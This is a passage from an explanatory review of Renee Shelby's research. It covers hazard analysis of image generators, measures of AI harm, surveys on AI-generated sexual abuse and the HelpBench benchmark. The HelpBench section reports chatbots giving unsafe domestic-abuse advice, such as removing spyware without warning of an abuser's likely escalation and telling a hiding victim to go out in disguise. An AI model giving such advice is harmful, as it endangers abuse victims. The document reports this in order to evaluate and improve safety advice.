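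The interviewees liked the order both methods would bring, but several noticed that a team could complete an FMEA without thinking much about who would use the product. They preferred STPA's starting point, which is people and their values, although one ethicist warned that its diagrams would need crude proxies for social life. The interviewees also doubted that either method would suit a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all of its uses in advance. A product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward.

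These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, so the praise is weak evidence that the methods work. The complaints about incentives are more convincing, since the interviewees were describing their own jobs. Rismani and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which Martelaro and others interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

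Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a product should exist. Either one might make gender-guessing software slightly safer, but the objection to automating that guess would remain. The same is true of the app that makes sexual images.

### Trying the methods on image generators

The group next tried both methods on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, and read what companies had published. Rismani then led an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. She followed the standard procedures because the team wanted to know whether they would reveal social risks without modification.

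| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | One problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text removes new English words |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 | The product team gets no feedback from the filter on finished images |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 | The film-maker cannot write prompts in their native language |

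Rismani and colleagues report more than 50 failures and hazards in total. The counts for each stage add up to 94, so the researchers presumably counted a problem only once if both methods found it.

Developers may use a language filter to remove non-English text for ordinary technical reasons, but a filter with an outdated vocabulary may also remove recent English words. Marginalised groups coin many of those words, so the finished model may serve artists from these groups badly. Rismani and colleagues had not seen anyone discuss this failure before. They identified it by asking how one routine step in data preparation could go wrong, without any knowledge of the model's internals.

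STPA found some of the same problems, along with others in how departments deal with each other. In one, the responsible AI team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Tests of a finished model might reveal the resulting bad images, but not that the requirements arrived late.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the methods, because Rismani and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary brainstorm, and the analysts were researchers who already knew the literature on AI harms. Such a group might have produced a good list in the same 60-odd hours without any formal method. Several team members had some experience with FMEA and STPA, but nobody had ten years in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and the study does not show that a company changed a product because of it.

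### The 791 measures

Safety engineers also need measurements to detect when a system is becoming unsafe. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues examined the measures that computing researchers had proposed for 11 ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy. They screened 1,618 papers, kept 257 and extracted 791 measures.

Shelby and her co-authors distinguish between a hazard and a harm. Suppose that a bank's model approves 60% of men and 42% of women for loans. The ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.8, which indicates a hazard. The harm occurs when the bank turns down a woman who should have had a loan, and the ratio does not measure how that affected her.

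Only 213 of the measures, or 27%, had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. About 90% of the measures addressed just four principles (fairness, transparency, privacy and trust), and most tested a model or its output rather than the whole system. Most seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users then experienced.

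They also sorted the measures by the taxonomy's categories. Interpersonal harm had the most measures, with 231, followed by societal harm with 205, allocative with 198, representational with 104 and quality-of-service with 53. The interpersonal figure is misleading on its own, because nearly half of those measures concern privacy and none concerns technology-facilitated violence. Similarly, the societal measures deal only with information and the environment, not with culture, politics or the wider economy.

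Social scientists do measure such violence, usually by asking people about it, as Shelby later did in a survey on AI-generated sexual images, but the team searched computing research. The gap in that research suggests that developers who look for tests in computing papers are unlikely to find one for this kind of abuse.

The category totals also need some caution. Many measures fitted more than one kind of harm, and in those cases the researchers followed the original paper's framing. Two of them independently coded the first 100 measures and resolved their disagreements, then Rismani coded most of the rest. The main database search stopped in August 2023, so the collection misses most of the recent work on large language models.

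The group released its data in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Users can filter the measures by principle, part of the system or type of harm, and the group plans to let other researchers add new ones. A regulator could use the dataset to see which harms have few measures, though inclusion doesn't guarantee that a measure is valid.

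### Published work that touches on AI safety

In most of these papers, "safety" means preventing harm from products that people already use or soon will. AI safety researchers also use the word to mean preventing a very capable system from pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and ensuring that people can still correct it or shut it down.

None of the taxonomy's 20 sub-types covers that danger. The one titled "loss of agency or control" concerns people's control over their own lives, for example when software profiles them and they cannot contest the result. Human extinction and AI assistance with biological weapons are not sub-types either. The nearest entries cover financial "flash crashes", the use of algorithms as weapons of war and the erosion of democracy.

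The search terms explain much of the omission of extreme risks. All eight phrases were about harm, and they did not include "alignment" or "existential risk", the terms researchers usually use when discussing loss of control of AI. The taxonomy papers and the safety-engineering studies contain no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe and no argument that the subject is a distraction, so the omission does not show what Shelby thinks about extreme risks.

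STPA could in principle help with questions of human control, since analysts use it to identify who controls a system, by what actions and with what feedback. The group used it for more everyday problems, such as badly set filters and late instructions.

Shelby's most direct link to the wider debate is "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024), a long report led by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on AI systems that act on behalf of their users. The computer science bibliography dblp lists her as the 17th of 57 authors. The list does not show which parts she wrote, so the report is poor evidence of her own views.

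Shelby is also the second of eight authors on "Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models" (2024) and one of six on "Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models" (2023). Both papers are about harmful content from generative models, so they are much closer to the taxonomy than to the debate over losing control of AI.

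## Interviews, surveys and tests on generative AI and online safety

Computing researchers' measures miss some kinds of abuse, which researchers usually have to study by asking the people who experience it or reading what they write. Shelby has worked on both kinds of study, and on others about people who build AI or use it in their jobs. She led one on artists, but most have other first authors. On several, the later names are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed.

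### Focus groups and workshops

Two early studies dealt with image generators. Rida Qadri, Shelby and two colleagues asked South Asian participants about text-to-image models for *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023). Participants said the pictures often showed their cultures as an outsider might see them. Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh asked 15 artists from ten countries how they thought generators caused harm and what might reduce it for *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (2024). Developers have since replaced those models, so some of the faults may be gone.

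Díaz and colleagues published their study of technology workers at a 2026 conference but held its seven focus groups in October and November 2023. The 30 participants, all in the United States, included engineers, product managers, designers, writers, policy analysts and communications staff. Only four worked on training models. The researchers presented deliberately blunt statements, for example that clear guidelines existed for "humanlike" AI, and asked participants to vote on each one and then debate it.

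The workers described six hazards: extra labour, misplaced trust, convincing fakes, worse dealings with customers and other people, uneven knowledge of AI, and job losses. A policy analyst had left an employer because forged identity documents were arriving faster than she could deal with them. A user researcher had to persuade an interviewee that she was not a bot. A content manager recalled that AI had suggested a blog article on cleaning a microwave's filter, which seemed sensible to her until she remembered that you have to throw those filters away.

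Díaz and colleagues distinguish humanlike design, which a company can change, from anthropomorphism, people's tendency to see human qualities in things. They class both as hazards rather than harms. They point out that engineers write most tests of AI, while staff in other jobs notice different dangers. Of 35 quotations about fraud and abuse, 27 came from policy analysts. But the study included only three policy analysts, so the count may mostly reflect what those three wanted to talk about. Focus groups are good for learning what worries people have and how they reason about them, but not how common those worries are. Confidentiality agreements also kept participants from discussing particular product decisions.

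In one project, school social workers wrote the test themselves. Anna Kawakami, Shelby and colleagues held eight workshops with 19 people from one local organisation, according to Google Research. The workers wanted to know how well a language model could challenge them to reflect on their own assumptions and biases. They wrote 16 test cases, each about a difficult classroom situation, and the model had to produce questions to help a social worker prepare for a meeting with the teaching team. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) has since used the cases as seed examples.

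The workers also wrote the marking scheme, which a second language model applied. Its ratings agreed strongly with theirs, and the test distinguished between six leading models. This is reasonable evidence that people with no background in AI can design a working evaluation of it. Finding out whether a model that scores well makes anyone a better social worker would need a study of the work itself. The 19 workers were also colleagues at one organisation, so they may share ideas about good practice that others would dispute.

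### Requests for help on Reddit

For *Understanding Help-Seeking and Help-Giving on Social Media for Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024), Wei, Consolvo and colleagues read existing posts on Reddit, a discussion site where most users are anonymous, rather than holding a workshop, where participants know that researchers are listening. Image-based sexual abuse means creating, sharing or threatening to share real or synthetic intimate images of a person without consent. Wei and colleagues also included unwanted requests for such images and unwanted receipt of them.

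The researchers started with 5.7 million posts from 43 forums on relationships, advice, scams and sex, dated April 2020 to September 2023. They used language models to pick out about 113,000 in which people seemed to be asking for help with this kind of abuse. In a test on posts whose content was already known, the method found 79 of 80 relevant posts and wrongly flagged 3 of 197 others.

Because relevant posts are rare, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If the method wrongly flagged the same proportion of the whole collection, it would have produced about 87,000 false alarms, most of the published total of 113,000. Three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the true total could be close to the published one or a fraction of it. This uncertainty does not affect the main analysis, because researchers checked those 261 posts by hand.

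| Type of abuse | Posts | Victims, where stated (women / men) | Perpetrator a stranger | Perpetrator a partner or ex-partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to expose images unless paid | 50 | 1 / 26 | 48 | 0 |
| Threats with other demands | 46 | 13 / 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Fake explicit images | 51 | 11 / 22 | 31 | 9 |
| Pressure to send images | 45 | 25 / 3 | 12 | 23 |
| Unwanted explicit images received | 41 | 18 / 2 | 26 | 4 |
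| Real images taken, kept or shared without consent | 45 | 27 / 3 | 6 | 23 |
| Recorded sexual assault | 40 | 26 / 9 | 8 | 12 |

Some posts describe several types, so the rows add up to more than 261. Because the researchers aimed for at least 40 posts of each type, readers cannot tell from the numbers which type is most common. The researchers also had to infer gender from wording, and many posts contained nothing to infer it from.

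Surprisingly, men outnumber women two to one in the row on fake images. Blackmail explains much of this. In 27 of the 51 posts, someone was demanding money, often after pasting the victim's face onto another body. Only three posts mentioned known or suspected use of AI. Even crude fakes frightened victims, because their parents might not be able to tell that the images were fake.

More than half of the posters wrote while the abuse was still happening. Two-thirds had already tried something, usually pleading with the perpetrator or cutting off contact. Fewer had reported the abuse to a platform or secured their accounts. Often a platform could do little because the images were on the perpetrator's phone.

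### How common AI-generated abuse is

A survey can estimate how many people have had such an experience if it reaches a representative sample of the public. Shelby's main survey covers Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* describes the project as a collaboration between three Australian universities and Google's Trust & Safety Research team, funded by Google. The researchers included Nicola Henry, a socio-legal scholar at RMIT, and Rebecca Umbach, a criminologist at Google. Umbach, Henry and Shelby write in *AI-Generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that Umbach's earlier research helped change how victims report images to Google.

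In July and August 2024 the team surveyed 7,230 people. Google Research reports that 15.1% had experienced image-based sexual abuse involving digitally altered images, including 7.0% who had experienced abuse involving AI-generated ones. Just over half of those affected did not report any AI involvement. Rates were higher among people under 35, LGBTQ+ people, people of colour and people with disabilities. The most common responses were blocking someone on a platform (69.2%) and reporting to the platform (56.8%).

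Men reported the abuse more often than women did, while women reported a wider range of harms and worse emotional and social effects. This seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concludes that non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI overwhelmingly targets women and girls. Both may be right, because a count of images on the internet gives great weight to women whose faces appear in thousands of fakes, whereas a survey counts each person once and includes threats that never led to publication. The Reddit posts suggest that many of those threats are made to men by strangers who want money. A survey also misses victims who don't know about the images.

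*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports an earlier survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, which covered image-based sexual abuse of any kind. Of those surveyed, 22.6% had experienced it. Rates were similar for men and women, but women reported greater harm. Nearly a third of the victims had told nobody.

The 7.0% figure is less certain than its decimal place suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The two surveys covered different countries and asked about different things, so the difference does not show that the problem tripled. Careless answers can also inflate the figure when the experience is uncommon. If only 2% of the 7,230 respondents had ticked "yes"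 without reading the question, they would make up more than a quarter of the apparent victims.

Newer data come from Australia, though not from Shelby's team. For *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (2026), Cubitt, Logos and colleagues ran a nationally representative survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 early in 2026. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* reports that AI featured in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), at least one respondent in 25 (about 4%) had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. Even with friends included, that is lower than the 7.0% of adults who, in 2024, reported it happening to them. Different survey questions may explain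 the gap, but it is another reason to treat 7.0% as a rough estimate.

IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 397 reports in 2025 in which a child believed some of the imagery was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. These are reports to one service, which has let children mark images as suspected fakes only since 2025, so part of the rise may come from more children using the option.

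### Attitudes and remedies

The same project used a vignette study, in which respondents judge short invented situations whose details the researchers vary, to ask people what they thought of the abuse. *‘It's still abuse’* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), which Shelby co-wrote, reports the answers of 7,231 people, presumably the same sample despite a difference of one person. Respondents strongly condemned AI-generated sexual abuse, although few knew much about the technology. They judged it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and worse to make images for distribution than for private use.

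Henry and colleagues therefore argue that technical fixes and punishment are not enough. They want ethical data governance, or rules for how organisations collect and use people's data, and digital sexual literacy, or education about sex and consent online. They also propose restorative justice, in which the person responsible has to face the harm and help repair it. Shelby's support for this position is consistent with her criticism of purely technical and police-centred remedies well before she joined Google.

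The survey is the best support for the education proposal. If people think a fake matters less when it shows a celebrity or is made for private use, a teacher can discuss that belief with them. In *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), with Shelby as third author, studied people who make, share or view such images. PsyPost summarised one finding in the headline *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Someone who thinks of the abuse as a joke might respond to education. But attitudes are not evidence that lessons reduce offending or that victims want a restorative process, and the vignettes tested neither. It is also hard to see how restorative justice would work with an anonymous blackmailer in another country.

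### Digital-safety attacks in the United States

*Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026), on which Shelby is the seventh of nine authors, reports a survey that covers sexual images among many other dangers. Morning Consult polled 5,001 American adults between 15 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, using quotas for age, gender, education, race and region. Respondents said whether they had ever experienced each of ten attacks, and 74.0% had experienced at least one. The most common were scams and phishing (49.7%) and hacked accounts (41.3%), while 16.2% of respondents had been stalked. Private photos or information had been shared without permission for 16.3%, and another 10.6% didn't know whether this had happened to them, the highest level of uncertainty for any attack.

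Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) reported almost the same total, 73%, using a panel that gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. The match is partly coincidental because the two surveys used different lists of attacks. Pew's figure for hacked accounts, 29%, differs from the other survey's by 12 percentage points.

The more original part of the survey covers ten risk factors, which are circumstances that earlier researchers had linked to danger online, such as being well known, depending on others for help with technology, or lacking time and money. Respondents rated 18 statements from 1 to 10, and those who gave a 7 or higher to any statement about a risk factor were counted as having it. Heung and colleagues report that 85% had at least one, though their breakdown by number of factors implies 83%. Nearly half were short of time or money,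 and they had higher odds of experiencing several kinds of attack.

The statements measure how people see themselves. A third of respondents counted as prominent, including a woman who described herself as a small town's only neighbourhood nurse. Any one of three statements could qualify someone as prominent, while only one could qualify someone as a political target. Men had 1.4 times the odds of women of counting as marginalised, and race made no significant difference. One man explained that straight, white, conservative Christians were unpopular. These answers show how people feel online, but they are a poor guide to the hierarchies of race and gender that Shelby's earlier work was about.

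The survey also cannot show what causes what. People who had known someone who tried to harm them had higher odds of each of the ten attacks, but this is partly circular, because a woman stalked by a former partner would answer yes to both questions. Someone may also feel unable to afford a recovery because a scam has already taken her savings. Heung and colleagues did not ask when or how often the attacks happened, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the 18 statements.

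### HelpBench

People who face these attacks now often ask a chatbot what to do. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests the quality of the advice with 450 questions, 50 on each of nine topics, including scams, harassment and lost accounts. Shelby is one of eight authors. The questions came from Reddit posts from 2021 to 2024, which the researchers reworded to protect the people who wrote them.

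Each question has its own rubric, a list of facts that a good answer should include and errors that it should avoid, worth one, two, three or five points each. Six researchers wrote the rubrics, sometimes starting from a draft by Google's Gemini, and a second expert checked each one. One question is about Tor, a network that hides what its users do online, and about "bridges", which are unlisted ways into it. Here is how an imagined answer would score on the facts:

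| Criterion | Points available | Imagined answer | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that a full list of bridges is hard to get | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that extra software can disguise the traffic | 5 | No | 0 |
| Confirms that governments can find and block bridges | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Avoids claiming that governments can easily block them all | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Avoids claiming that bridges do not hide Tor use | 5 | Yes | 5 |
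| Total | 21 | | 16 (76%) |

Every rubric also has standard criteria for clarity, relevance and tone. Because avoiding an error earns points, an answer with no useful facts would still get 8 of these 21 points. An answer would have to lose at least 8 points to fall below 65% on the facts, so a score that low usually means a serious omission or mistake.

Scoring 40,500 answers by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the rubrics. They compared its scores with experts' scores for one answer to each question. The correlation was 0.96 for facts and 0.78 for delivery, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so the automatic scores for facts are more trustworthy. The products Gemini scored included Google's own, but an OpenAI model came first.

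Meiklejohn and colleagues published the results in June 2026. They tested 18 models from seven families, asking each question five times. The table covers 15 of the 18.

| Family | Versions include | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT 4.1, 5.0, 5.3 | 87% (GPT 5.0) |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 84% (Opus 4.6) |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro | 84% (3 Flash) |
| Qwen | 3, 3.6 Plus | 83% (3.6 Plus) |
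| Grok | 4, 4.20 | 83% (4) |
| GLM | 4.6, 5.1 | 82% (5.1) |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 | 80% (3.2) |

The mean score was 82%. Models did best on scams (88%) and worst on the tools victims of image-based abuse are likely to need, those for blocking, reporting or removing content (77%). Newer versions were rarely much better than older ones, with the exception of Qwen, which gained 16 points.

Meiklejohn and colleagues say that one in ten answers fell below 65%, but their detailed figure is 14%, or about one in seven. The share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

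The worst failures concerned domestic abuse. When asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that an abuser who suddenly loses access may become violent. One model told a person hiding from an abuser to visit a shop in disguise, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday." A test that detects such advice begins to fill the gap Shelby and her co-authors had found in the computing literature. However, the test covers only single questions in English, and experts' approval of an answer is only indirect evidence that following it will make someone safer.

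Some of the criticisms also reflect a platform's point of view. Meiklejohn and colleagues fault models for advising users who have lost an account to write to a named executive or complain publicly on social media, because companies could not cope if everyone did so. They concede that these tactics sometimes work. Suggesting them may be the better advice for a user who has no other way to reach the company.
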